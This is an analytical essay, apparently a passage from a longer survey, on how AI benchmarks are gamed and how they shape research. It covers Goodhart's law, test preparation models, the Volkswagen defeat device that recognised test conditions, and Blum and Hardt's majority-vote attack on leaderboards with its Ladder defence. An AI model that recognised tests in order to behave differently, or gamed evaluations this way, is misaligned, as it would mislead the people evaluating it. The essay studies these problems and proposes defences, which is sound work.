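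Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with a goal of its own. The maker of a coding benchmark wants to find out which model is the best programmer, while a developer wants its model to come first. If the developer pays people to write thousands of practice tasks in the style of the benchmark, its model may come first without being the best programmer. A reward can create such a conflict where there was none. Manheim and Garrabrant repeat the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India offered money for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

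The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law overlaps with counterperformativity, and the banks that gamed the credit-rating models are an example of both. The investors whose automatic selling deepened the 1987 crash are an example of counterperformativity only, because they were not trying to raise any score. When a buyer overestimates the top model on a list, only Goodhart's law applies, because the buyer has not changed the model.

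### Gaming and improvement

A developer who works towards a benchmark is not necessarily gaming it. In a 1991 economics paper, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered an employee who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A bonus for the measurable tasks makes the employee work harder on them and give less attention to the others. For example, if schools paid teachers by their pupils' test scores, teachers might spend less time encouraging curiosity. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do better to pay a fixed wage, even if some of the work can be measured well.

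Their model explains why people neglect what a test leaves out. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) examines how people raise their scores on what a test includes. A student can raise an exam mark by studying or by cheating, and the teacher sees only the mark. The paper asks when the student will choose to study.

The answer depends on how much each kind of effort raises the score. Suppose that a developer has 10 units of effort to divide between improving a model's general skill and preparing it for one particular test. Each unit raises skill or preparation by one point, and

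score = general skill + *k* × test-specific preparation

The number *k* is the return on preparation compared with the return on skill. If the developer cares only about the score, everything goes into whichever pays better:

| *k* | Effort on skill | Effort on preparation | Rise in score | Rise in ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The developer in the first row has the more impressive score, but the model is no better than before. The difference comes from the test, not from honesty, since both developers want the same thing. *k* will probably be high if the questions are public and closely resemble one another. It will be low if they are varied and hard to predict, and the easiest way to do well may then be to get better at the subject.

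In practice, preparation probably has diminishing returns. Suppose the first four units, which teach the model the format and the common types of question, raise the score by 2 points each, and each further unit raises it by half a point. The developer will then spend four units on preparation and six on skill. The score rises by 14 points and ability by 6, so the benchmark has led to a real improvement, but the score overstates it.

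Kleinberg and Raghavan show that adding a second measure can remove the incentive to cheat. In their classroom example, a teacher bases the grade on an exam and homework. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each mark, an hour of cheating on the exam adds 3 points to the exam mark, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 points to the homework mark. If only the exam counts, the student will cheat. If both count equally, the student will study, even though cheating raises each mark faster, because an hour of study adds 4 points in total and an hour of either kind of cheating adds 3.

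In general, the teacher can get the student to study only if earning the same marks by cheating takes longer. In this example, replacing one hour of study takes 40 minutes of each kind of cheating, or 80 minutes in all. If cheating added 5 points an hour instead of 3, the replacement would take only 48 minutes, and no grading scheme that rewards higher marks could persuade the student to study.

This is an argument for judging AI models on many benchmarks, because general skill should help with all of them. Using many benchmarks helps only if each one needs its own preparation. If a developer finds a trick that works on every multiple-choice test, those tests are in effect a single test.

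The best investment also depends on how far ahead a developer plans. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes an earlier model with several rounds, in which improvement carries over to later rounds but gaming does not. In the example with *k* = 2, suppose a new benchmark replaces the old one each year for three years. Ten units of skill add 10 points every year, or 30 in total, while ten units of preparation add 20 points once. A developer who plans for all three years will therefore invest in skill, while one who needs a good score for next month's release will invest in preparation.

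The temptation may also depend on how close a competitor is to winning. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people who must pass a threshold and can choose either improvement, which takes a lot of effort but is certain to work, or manipulation, which takes little effort but may fail. Those just below the threshold tend to choose manipulation because they need only a little luck. If improvement takes little enough effort, people further away choose to improve. By analogy, we would expect the most gaming from developers a point or two short of the state of the art.

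### Law schools and school tests

American law schools were competing in the U.S. News & World Report rankings long before AI companies competed on leaderboards. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied the effects in "Rankings and Reactivity" (2007), drawing on interviews with people at the schools. The ranking combined several figures, including schools' reputations, their students' admission test scores and their graduates' employment rates. To improve these figures, schools moved scholarship money towards applicants with high test scores. Some put students with low scores into part-time programmes, which the ranking did not count, and some gave temporary jobs to their own unemployed graduates.

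These tactics made the ranking less accurate, but other responses made it more accurate. Applicants used the ranking to choose a school, so a school that fell a few places because of a trivial difference could still expect weaker applicants the following year. The lawyers and academics who rated schools' reputations knew little about most of them, and past rankings influenced their opinions. Schools that ranked highly therefore tended to acquire the students and the reputation that the ranking had attributed to them. Espeland and Sauder describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, and it happened in the same schools as the gaming, in response to the same ranking.

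Such cases are hard to judge from the published figures. A law school's average admission score could rise because the school attracted better students or because it moved weaker ones to the evening programme.

For school tests, one way to find out is to give pupils another test. Daniel Koretz, an expert on educational testing, and his colleagues did this in a large American school district and reported the results in 1991. The district had used one standardised test for several years and then switched to a similar one. Average scores in third-grade mathematics fell by about half a school year after the switch, then climbed back to roughly their old level over the next few years. When the researchers then gave the old test to a sample of pupils, scores on it had fallen by about as much as scores on the new one had risen.

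If the pupils had been learning more mathematics, they should have done better on both tests. Instead they did well on whichever test their teachers were preparing them for. An unfamiliar layout may explain some of the difference, but a child who has learned to multiply should not lose half a year's progress because of it.

Koretz does not condemn all test preparation. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote his list of seven kinds: working more effectively, teaching more, working harder, reallocation, alignment, coaching and cheating. Supporters of testing want the first three, and nobody defends cheating. Reallocation, alignment and coaching are harder to judge. Reallocation, for example, means giving more time to the topics on the test. Pupils benefit if these topics are more important than the ones they displace, but if the test is meant to represent the whole subject, the score will still exaggerate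 what they know.

### What a benchmark describes

Barnesian performativity requires a representation that can be more or less accurate, such as the Black-Scholes formula. One could object that a benchmark is an instrument, like a thermometer, and cannot be true or false. On this view, developers may use benchmarks well or badly, but their use cannot make a benchmark more accurate, because it does not describe anything.

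The objection is right that the questions themselves, such as the problem about Beth's cookies, make no claim about any model. But people publish benchmarks with a claim that links the score to a construct, for example that a model with a higher score on GSM8K is better at multi-step mathematical reasoning. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, makes this point about ImageNet. Few people need a program that sorts photographs into ImageNet's particular categories, but researchers valued a high score because they took it as evidence that a model could handle images in general.

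This linking claim can be false, and its accuracy can change. According to Nguyen, it holds only if the model has not trained on the benchmark's data and has learned the intended concept. Image classifiers can fail the second condition by relying on the background, so that they recognise cows much more readily on grass than on a beach. Similarly, if an office manager warms the thermostat with a lamp, the reading is still correct for the air around the sensor, but it no longer indicates whether the staff are cold.

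The referent of the claim, in Ortmann's sense, is therefore the relationship between scores and ability among the models that exist at a given time. Using a benchmark is Barnesian if it brings that relationship closer to what the benchmark's makers claim. In principle, early models might pass a reasoning test by exploiting patterns in the wording, and developers who want higher scores might then find that such tricks raise scores only up to a point and that they have to teach the models to reason. A high score would then be better evidence of reasoning than before.

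### When the target is built to order

An AI model's developers decide what data to train it on and what behaviour to reward, and they can change almost anything about it if they dislike its score. In Ortmann's terms, the referent, here the model, is highly malleable. Nobody had this kind of control over option prices when they moved towards the Black-Scholes formula.

Nguyen observes that researchers in most sciences test things mainly to understand them, while in AI evaluation has also become a primary way of improving them. Once a benchmark has defined an objective, developers can often reach it by sustained optimisation. In this respect, a benchmark resembles the specification in a customer's order. If a town orders a bridge that can carry 40 tonnes and the engineers build one, the bridge meets the specification because the engineers designed it to.

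A customer usually wants more than a specification can express. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that met American emissions limits in the official test because their software recognised the test conditions and reduced emissions only then. On the road, the cars emitted many times the legal limit. The cars were as malleable as any AI model, and Volkswagen used that malleability to satisfy the test instead of its purpose. Building something to order makes it easier to achieve the purpose of a test, and also easier to satisfy the test alone. Developers can give a model the ability that a benchmark is supposed to measure, which nobody could do for a market, but they can also fit a model to the test more exactly than any teacher could fit a pupil.

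A rise in models' ability alone doesn't show that a benchmark was performative. When MacKenzie compared option prices before and after traders adopted the formula, he was looking at the same exchange. The models at the top of a leaderboard this year are different from last year's, and they may have had more computing power and more data, so their ability might have risen just as much if nobody had written the benchmark.

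### A test to separate the two

To tell Barnesian performativity from Goodhart's law, we need to distinguish four things that people often treat as the same. The first is the score on the benchmark. The second is the score on a fresh test, which has new questions made by the same recipe that no model has seen. The third is the construct, the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, which researchers can estimate only with other kinds of tasks that require it. The fourth is usefulness in practice. For a benchmark of bug fixes, the fresh test would use bugs reported after the models' training ended. The construct might be software engineering as a whole, including design and code review. Usefulness would be whether a company using the model gets working software sooner or at lower cost.

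The pattern of rises and failures to rise indicates what developers have achieved:

| Score | Fresh test | Other tests of the construct | Usefulness | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Flat | Flat | Flat | The model has learned particular questions, or its developers were lucky |
| Up | Up | Flat | Flat | The model has learned this type of question |
| Up | Up | Up | Flat | The ability is real, but something else limits its use |
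| Up | Up | Up | Up | The ability is real and useful |

The second row is easy to overlook. A fresh test detects memorised answers well but has the same format, subject and grading as the original. The X-ray model that had learned to detect chest drains would also have done well on fresh X-rays from the same hospitals. Koretz's study was a stricter check because the other test came from a different publisher.

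The situation in the third row need not be anybody's fault. A model may be excellent at software engineering and still be too slow or expensive for most companies, or its users may not trust it enough to let it work alone. If an ability turns out to have little commercial value, that is a failure of the benchmark only if the benchmark claimed to measure commercial value.

Knowing what rose is half of the test. The other half concerns fit, which is how accurately one can infer the construct from the score. Suppose that models once scored 40% on a benchmark of mathematics problems and solved 30% of the problems that users brought to them. Some years later they score 80%, and three things might have happened:

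| | Benchmark score | Success with users' problems | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| Later, if fit improves | 80% | 78% | 2 points |
| Later, if only the score rises | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| Later, if both rise but fit worsens | 80% | 55% | 25 points |

The second row would be Barnesian performativity if people's use of the benchmark caused the change, and the third would be Goodhart's law in its purest form. In the fourth row, the models have become much better at mathematics, perhaps because of the benchmark, but the score has become a less accurate measure of their ability. The developer who spent four units of effort on preparation and six on skill is in this situation. Whether it looks like a success or a failure depends on whether one considers only the rise in ability or only the score's accuracy. Ability could also rise with no change in the score's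 accuracy. The benchmark would then have worked as a goal, and its use would be effective in MacKenzie's sense.

The gap in the table is a crude measure of fit. If every model scored 25 points too high, readers could subtract 25, and the ranking would be correct. A large gap is most misleading when it varies between models, because readers can't tell which developers prepared for the test. A better measure is the typical error when someone uses the scores to predict success elsewhere.

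When the leading models all score between 95% and 99% on a benchmark, the differences between them are mostly noise. Their scores will then correlate poorly with anything, even if all the models are superb and nobody has gamed the test. The benchmark can no longer rank these models, as with MNIST, but it may still show correctly that they can all do the task. A fair comparison of correlations at two dates should therefore use models with a similar range of ability at each date.

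The remaining step, usually the hardest, is to show that the use of the benchmark caused the change. Researchers can compare models whose developers aimed at a benchmark with similar models whose developers did not, or compare abilities that benchmarks cover with abilities they leave out. This is easier if the benchmark has a peculiarity that would leave a distinctive trace, as the option formula did in the flattening of implied volatilities. Suppose a popular coding benchmark contains only Python programs. If models improve much faster in Python than in other languages equally common in their training data, the benchmark has probably influenced their development. Whether fit improved is a separate question, because the models may really have become better at Python while the benchmark was presented as a measure of programming in general.

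### When people redefine the construct

Any benchmark becomes perfectly accurate if the ability it tests is defined as whatever it measures. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence this way, writing that it is what the tests test. If mathematical reasoning means whatever GSM8K measures, a model with a higher score has more of it by definition, and no evidence could show otherwise. The contractors in Texarkana defended themselves by arguing that everybody had agreed to define the goal as a higher score on that one test, and that the contractors had achieved it.

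Redefinition of this kind makes a claim agree with the world by changing what the claim means. That agreement makes it look like Barnesian performativity, but in Ortmann's scheme it is closer to constitutive performativity, in which a statement creates the thing it refers to. Redefinition can still have important effects. People at law schools who spent years trying to improve their ranking sometimes came to think of a good law school as one with high admission scores and a high employment rate, and gave less weight to qualities that the ranking left out. Similarly, an AI researcher may start by treating a benchmark as a rough guide to reasoning and end up using "reasoning" to mean the skill that the benchmark rewards.

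The opposite also happens. Nguyen notes that what counted as intelligence has shifted as AI systems succeeded at tasks that once seemed to require it. If people decide that an ability was never really reasoning as soon as a model acquires it, the benchmark for that ability will appear to have failed even if the model has improved a lot.

For this reason, the test has to use the construct as people understood it before developers began aiming at the benchmark. This is sometimes difficult because the original idea may have been vague, and Bean and colleagues found that some benchmarks' makers never defined it. Some changes of meaning are also justified. Physicists had good reason to revise their concept of temperature as thermometers improved, since the new concept explained more than the old one.

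A benchmark's makers can also correct an exaggerated claim about what it measures. Suppose they announce a test of software engineering, discover that high-scoring models are poor at designing new programs, and from then on describe it as a test of fixing small bugs in well-known Python projects. The score immediately fits the stated construct better. This is good scientific practice, but it isn't performativity, because the models haven't changed.

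## How benchmark scores decide which research gets done

A benchmark can change what AI models can do only by changing what researchers work on. First, researchers adopt a dataset as the standard test for a problem, and reviewers and funders begin to ask for better scores on it. Other teams then copy the methods that raise the score, while other methods lose people and money.

### How a dataset becomes the standard

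Researchers often adopt a benchmark because it is convenient. Around 1960, several American laboratories were writing programs to read handwriting, but each had tested only its own. Highleyman and Kamentsky of Bell Labs asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards. Other laboratories asked for copies, and Highleyman offered to post them to anyone for the cost of copying and shipping. Researchers made the collection their standard, even though he warned that it was an "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard".

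*AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) recounts this episode and describes a similar pattern today. A team picks a dataset because it is available or familiar. If the team's model does well and other researchers cite it, later teams have to use the same dataset to show that their own models are better. Anyone who builds an improved dataset usually has to report results on the old one too, so researchers can keep using a benchmark after its flaws are known.

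*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) points out that a well-known benchmark also makes a paper look legitimate. Interviewees told Hardy and colleagues that the existence of a benchmark could make a subfield grow. A student choosing a topic has reason to prefer a problem that already has a benchmark, because it comes with free data, a list of methods to beat and a number to put in the abstract. Otherwise, the student has to argue for what would count as success.

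### Records and the research agenda

AI researchers have long disagreed about basic questions, such as whether a machine should follow logical rules or learn from examples. Once both camps accept the same benchmark, they can compete without agreeing on a theory. Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, calls this "normalizing research", after Thomas Kuhn's term "normal science" for puzzle-solving within an accepted framework. Outsiders also distrusted AI researchers. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared those working on speech recognition to "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". A shared benchmark lets a funder follow the researchers' progress without understanding either camp's theory.

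Each record then becomes the result that the next team tries to beat. Campolo observes that the state of the art refers to the best result now, not to a final goal, so researchers expect the future to bring more small improvements of the same kind. He considers this a conservative way to think about progress. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, read him as arguing that declaring a state of the art is a performative act that shapes research agendas. Campolo himself presents his claims only as hypotheses, and adds that scores cannot explain why researchers chose a particular benchmark. A new record affects other researchers' work only if they care about that benchmark.

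Orr and Kang compare benchmarking to a sport. The lines on a basketball court define what counts as a three-pointer, and because every court has the same lines, a win in Toronto is comparable to a win in New Orleans. A shared dataset likewise defines what counts as success and makes the results of different AI models comparable. Their clearest example is the Netflix Prize. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. It released 100 million ratings and kept others secret for testing. About 40,000 teams entered, and in the final hours competitors kept refreshing the leaderboard.

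A team led by researchers from AT&T reached the target in June 2009, but Netflix never used its solution. The winning entry combined 104 algorithms, and Netflix's engineers decided that the extra accuracy did not justify the work of running it. The entry did solve the problem Netflix had set, since its predictions worked on ratings the team had never seen. But predicting star ratings had become less important to Netflix, which had started streaming films in 2007 and could now see what people watched, paused and abandoned.

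The comparison with sport also fails here, because an AI benchmark is supposed to measure something beyond the competition itself, and a basketball score isn't. A benchmark competition can therefore be fair, exciting and well run and still direct thousands of people towards the wrong goal.

### How concentrated research became

Koch and colleagues measured how far researchers had converged on the same datasets between 2015 and 2020. They used Papers With Code, a website that catalogued machine-learning papers with their datasets and results. Their main analysis covered 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as sentiment analysis and face recognition. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income:

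*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*| / (2*n* × Σⱼ *xⱼ*)

Here *n* is the number of datasets and *xᵢ* is the number of times researchers used dataset *i*. Koch and colleagues multiplied the result by *n*/(*n* − 1) to correct for small samples. A value of 0 means researchers used all the datasets equally often, and 1 means they used only one.

Suppose a task has four datasets, one used 70 times and the others 10 times each. The formula gives 0.45, and the correction raises this to 0.60, which was the median for all tasks in 2020. After allowing for the size and age of each task, the researchers estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 in five years. In the example, this would mean the leading dataset's share had grown from about 62% to 70%. Concentration rose more slowly, if at all, in language research, where the estimate depended on the details of the statistical model.

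In most tasks, more than half of the papers used datasets that other researchers had built for a different task. ImageNet, for example, was built to test object recognition and later used to test image generation. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the study, twelve institutions had created the datasets behind more than half of all recorded uses.

Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021), in *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, analysed about 2,000 results on 25 benchmarks and grouped the researchers into communities. Communities that were hybrid, spanned several institutions and kept trying were more likely to improve the state of the art. Persistence may have been partly a result of success, since a team that does well has a reason to continue. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warn against extending their findings beyond the popular benchmarks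 they selected.

These two studies describe the field before ChatGPT, but more recent data on academic papers look similar. *AgentExpt* (2025) covers 108,825 papers and finds that the reuse rate for baselines, the older methods that researchers compare their own against, has stayed above 70% in recent years. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) finds that a few datasets dominate recommendation research, while many others rarely appear.

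Concentration is not necessarily bad. Researchers may converge on a dataset because it is the best one, and they need some common tests and baselines to compare methods. These figures also don't show that researchers' ideas became more alike, since many teams could use ImageNet to test different theories.

### One dominant approach

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) use interviews, archives and computational analysis to trace AI research from 1956 to 2021, and argue that its ideas did become more alike. They distinguish "organic" evaluation, in which researchers gradually judge a discovery by trying to use it and weigh its accuracy against qualities such as simplicity and explanatory power, from "formal" evaluation, in which somebody chooses one or two measures in advance, as in a clinical trial. Most sciences use both, but AI came to rely mainly on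 formal evaluation, measured by benchmark accuracy.

After 2012, researchers found that they could raise accuracy quite reliably by giving neural networks more data and computing power. Other approaches had no comparable way to improve. Eriksson and colleagues summarise Koch and Peterson's finding that several of these approaches faded quickly after about 2014. These included support vector machines, which separate categories by drawing a boundary between examples, and Bayesian networks, which represent how probabilities depend on one another. If a researcher needs a record benchmark score to publish in a prestigious venue, improving a method that already works is the safest choice.

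Koch and Peterson call the result an epistemic monoculture, by analogy with a farm that grows a single crop. It is very productive, but large neural networks are hard to interpret and use a lot of electricity, and collecting enough data to train them often violates privacy or copyright. A method that was slightly less accurate but much easier to understand would have ranked lower on the leaderboard.

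In Koch and Peterson's account, researchers judged every method by the one quality that scaling improves most reliably. That is a plausible reason why the field changed so quickly and completely, but it doesn't prove that benchmarks caused the monoculture. Koch and Peterson also give much of the credit to cheap computing, large datasets and investment by technology companies. Researchers may also have abandoned other methods because those methods were worse at things people cared about, and they might have done so without any leaderboard.

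### The dispute over chasing records

Critics call this culture "SOTA-chasing". Some object that record scores mean little. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) cites evidence that the choice of test set often affects a method's ranking more than the method's qualities do, and that the random numbers used to start training can change a score by more than the improvement a paper reports. It proposes judging papers by their ideas and designing experiments around those ideas. Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis (2025), in *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers*, go further and attack computational linguists' obsession with tables of results as irrelevant to knowledge, harmful to the environment and a source of social inequality.

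In *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) worry more about the ideas that researchers drop. They borrow the biological term "exaptation", which describes how a trait that evolved for one purpose becomes useful for another. Bones in the mammalian middle ear, for example, were once part of the jaw. An idea can be reused this way only if somebody preserves it until then. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues argue that benchmarks make it harder to preserve ideas.

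New methods are at a disadvantage because older ones have had years of tuning. Suppose an established method scores 75% and improves by one point a year, while a new one scores 60% and improves by four. They will draw level after five years, at 80%. If reviewers accept only papers with record scores, nobody can publish on the new method until then, and researchers may never do the work needed to improve it. But in the first year, reviewers can't easily distinguish the new method from one that will never get past 60%.

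Machine translation is one of the paper's examples. Researchers had tried neural networks for translation by 1997, but statistical methods based on counting phrases dominated until about 2014, when neural systems became competitive. Another example is the LSTM, a neural network for sequences such as speech. It attracted little attention when it appeared in 1997 because the field was moving to support vector machines, but it later powered widely used voice assistants.

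All of these ideas eventually succeeded, so they are weak evidence that benchmarks destroy good ideas. They may not even show a harmful delay. In 1997 nobody had the data or the computers to make neural translation work well, so more enthusiasm might have achieved little. "Generative Adversarial Nets", the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, also counts partly against the argument. It did not claim to beat existing methods, and one reviewer thought it might not be strong enough, but the conference accepted it.

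Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can observe the innovations researchers never pursued. They reply that conservationists protect species without knowing which will prove essential, and they cite a study in which the range of topics in AI research had stopped growing. This is a reasonable argument for supporting a wider range of research, but it doesn't indicate how many resources to devote to it. Their proposals are accordingly modest. For example, conferences could rank papers separately for novelty and performance, and accept the best from each ranking.

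They make a stronger case about AI safety. People disagree about what it means for a system to be safe, interpretable or aligned with human values, but not about whether a photograph contains a bird. If researchers settle on a benchmark for one of these disputed qualities too early, they may make rapid progress on a definition they adopted only because it came first.

### The defence of shared tests

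Shared tests settle disputes with little effort. Bledsoe and Browning reported that their program for reading handwriting recognised 78.4% of characters. When Highleyman and Kamentsky reproduced the method and tried it on their own punch cards, it recognised 19.6%. Without common data, the two groups could have argued for years about whose handwriting was more typical. The lower figure showed that the original result depended heavily on the original data, though it did not prove that the method was bad.

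Benchmarks also let outsiders compete. A wealthy institution pays to collect and label the data once, and then a student anywhere can download it and show that a new method works. The student doesn't need a famous supervisor or a reviewer who likes the theory behind the method. By contrast, Koch and Peterson write that AI researchers in the 1960s and 1970s formed rival camps that could not settle their differences, and that disappointment and a loss of funding followed.

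Neural networks are the best example of an unfashionable idea that won acceptance through benchmark results. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning was stigmatized, and that researchers began to change their minds only after it achieved striking results on a benchmark they understood. He thinks that without such benchmarks the change might have taken many more years or never happened.

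It was the second time benchmarks had helped overturn the dominant approach. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that DARPA's common tests had earlier encouraged the move from hand-written rules to machine learning. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because researchers broke the statistical rules by putting test sets online for everyone to use, and it worked anyway. Koch and Peterson agree with much of this. In their account, the field made its most dramatic progress largely because it let outsiders set its goals. They regard this as a challenge to the common belief that science needs free exploration to advance.

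Critics and defenders of benchmarks both cite the history of neural networks, and both have a point. Support vector machines did better on benchmarks in the late 1990s and neural networks did better in 2012, and each time most researchers worked on the method with the higher scores. Leaderboards were good at identifying which method worked best with the data and computers of the time, but they gave nobody a reason to keep working on a method that might work best 15 years later. Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and others kept working on neural networks while they were out of fashion. Lotfi and colleagues argue that selection by benchmark has benefited from this kind of long-term research more than it has encouraged it.

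The defence of leaderboards is about how a field should choose between existing methods, while the criticism is about where new methods come from. A field could therefore keep its leaderboards and also fund some researchers to work without trying to score well on them.

### What developers reported in 2025

By 2025 the most closely watched results came from companies' announcements of new models rather than academic papers. Baack and colleagues counted 231 benchmarks in that year's announcements of 139 models by 11 developers. Of these, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% in only one model release. This looks very different from a field in which everyone competes on ImageNet. When developers report such different tests, it is less obvious that any test is directing their research.

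The percentages overstate the disagreement because they count obscure and famous benchmarks equally. Suppose ten developers each report scores on the same five benchmarks and on two of their own. Of the 25 benchmarks they use, 80% appear in only one developer's announcements, but five of every seven reported scores are on the shared benchmarks. The real announcements also have a common core, though a smaller one. AIME 2025, a set of questions from the American mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of them. The tenth most popular benchmark appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16%.

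Developers may also have aimed at the same abilities through different tests. The researchers classified ten of the 15 most popular benchmarks as testing mathematics at least in part. A company that wanted to do well on most of the 15 had good reason to improve its models' mathematics, whichever benchmarks it advertised.

Having many little-used benchmarks isn't new, either. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) examined 1,688 benchmarks for vision and language and found that many had never come into wide use, during the same period in which Koch and colleagues found growing concentration. Most benchmarks are hardly used, but we can infer little from this about the influence of the popular ones.

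Developers increasingly write the tests themselves, which is a more serious problem for the claim that benchmarks steer research. Of the people who created the benchmarks in the 2025 announcements, 43.9% worked in industry and 39% in universities. For the benchmarks published in 2025, the figures were 49.3% and 33%. Developers reported their own models' scores on 36 benchmarks they had helped to create, more than half of which dated from 2025. The study covers only one year of announcements, so the trend is inferred from the benchmarks' publication dates, and the older benchmarks still in use may not be typical of their time.

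When DARPA wrote the test, the goal came from outside the laboratory, but when a company writes a test for something it has already decided to build, the research agenda may have led to the benchmark rather than the reverse. For example, all 12 benchmarks of strategic planning in the data came out in 2025, as developers were turning to agents. Some of these may have guided later work, but others may only have measured work already under way. A test that only its creator uses also has little influence on anyone else's research.

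Fragmentation therefore weakens the claim that a few public benchmarks decide what the leading developers work on, but it doesn't show that scores matter less to them. Announcements show only what a company chose to publicise, and companies run many other tests internally. A team that works every day to raise a private score is following a benchmark as closely as any Netflix Prize entrant did.

### An effect on research

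Most of this evidence supports effective performativity, MacKenzie's term for cases where using a representation affects what happens. The clearest case is the Netflix Prize, where tens of thousands of teams worked on predicting DVD ratings because Netflix had published the data and a target. They could hardly have done so without that data and target. Wilson's account of deep learning is also good evidence, because it identifies a step at which a score changed people's minds. Researchers' growing concentration on certain datasets is weaker evidence, since they may have had other reasons to converge.

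Barnesian performativity would also require a score on ImageNet, for example, to become a better guide to how well a model handles images in general. None of these studies tested whether this happened. They counted papers, datasets, records and announcements, and a count of papers that use ImageNet would be the same whether their models had learned to recognise cows or only the grass behind them.

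It can even be unclear which ability a score is supposed to indicate. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that Baack and colleagues examined presented it that way. Others listed it under reasoning or agents, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Working hard to raise such a score can influence developers' research for years without making the score a more accurate measure of any of these things.

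## What repeated use of one test set does to its results

A team that checks its score on the same test questions every day can learn something about the answers from its scores, even if the answers are secret and nobody has trained on them. If it keeps using earlier scores to choose models, it may end up with one that does better on those questions than on new questions of the same kind. Researchers call this adaptive overfitting.

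Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions. A developer submits a model's answers and scores 70.00%. She then changes the answer to the first question and submits again. If the score rises to 70.01%, the new answer is right, and if it falls to 69.99%, the old one was. By repeating this for every question, she can reach 100% without improving the model.

A developer who uses ordinary hill climbing, keeping each change that raises the test score, will keep some changes that helped only by luck on those particular questions. The model then depends on the test set, which breaks the first condition that Freiesleben and Zezulka give for a fair score.

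### Climbing a leaderboard by guessing

There is a much faster way to exploit the scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that works on any test with yes-or-no answers:

1. Submit many sets of random answers.
2. Keep the sets that score 50% or more.
3. Answer each question with the majority answer among the sets you kept.

On a test of 10,000 questions, random answers score 50%, give or take half a point. The sets that the attacker keeps score about 50.4% on average, so each is slightly more likely to be right than wrong on a given question. A majority vote adds up these slight advantages. If the attacker submits 1,000 random sets and keeps about 500, the vote will score about 57%. On new questions it will score 50%, because the attacker has learned nothing about the subject. Rounding the scores slightly doesn't prevent this. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning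 competitions, rounded them to five decimal places, but Blum and Hardt proved that the attack tolerates errors of up to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of questions. On this test, that is one percentage point.

How wrong can scores become? Suppose first that developers choose *k* models before seeing any scores on a test of *n* questions. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, then gives:

P(at least one score is wrong by more than *ε*) ≤ 2*k* × exp(−2*ε*²*n*)

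The exponential term shrinks so quickly that testing more models makes little difference. The likely error grows roughly as √(log *k* / *n*). If each model can depend on earlier scores, the worst possible error grows as √(*k* / *n*), which is much faster. For a test of 10,000 questions, the figures in percentage points are:

| Models tested | Error limit if models are fixed in advance (95% confidence) | √(*k* / *n*) | Gain from the guessing attack |
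|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 32 | 7 |
| 2,500 | 2.4 | 50 | 11 |

For 1,000 models, the two figures are therefore roughly 2 points and 30 points. The simple attack gains less than the figures in the third column because the formula √(*k* / *n*) leaves out a constant factor, but the attack's gain grows at the same rate as the formula.

Tests with more possible answers are harder to exploit. In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) proved that the maximum score inflation from reuse is smaller for such tests. In the same example, the maximum is about 10 points instead of 32 with 1,000 classes, as on ImageNet, ignoring constants and logarithms. A random guess among 1,000 classes is nearly always wrong, so its score reveals little about the right answers.

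### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt also proposed a defence, an algorithm called the Ladder that publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Suppose the margin is one point and the best score so far is 70%. A developer who submits a model that scores 70.6% sees 70% again. If the next model scores 71.4%, the developer sees 71%, because the Ladder also rounds scores to the nearest multiple of the margin.

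This defeats the guessing attack because the attacker can no longer tell most of the slightly lucky guesses from the unlucky ones. With a margin of one point, the published score can improve at most about 100 times, however many models people submit. Blum and Hardt proved that, for *k* submissions to a test of *n* questions, the published best score stays within about (log *k* / *n*)^(1/3) of the best model's true score. Ignoring constant factors, this bound is 9 points for 1,000 submissions to a 10,000-question test and only 11 points for a million. They also proved that no method can guarantee an error smaller than about √(log *k* / *n*), even if developers fix their models in advance.

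The guarantee covers only the best score so far. A developer whose model does not beat that score by the required margin does not find out how good the model is, which is acceptable in a competition but inconvenient for research. The guarantee also assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculated that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so if a participant uses ten accounts, the test set must be ten times as large.

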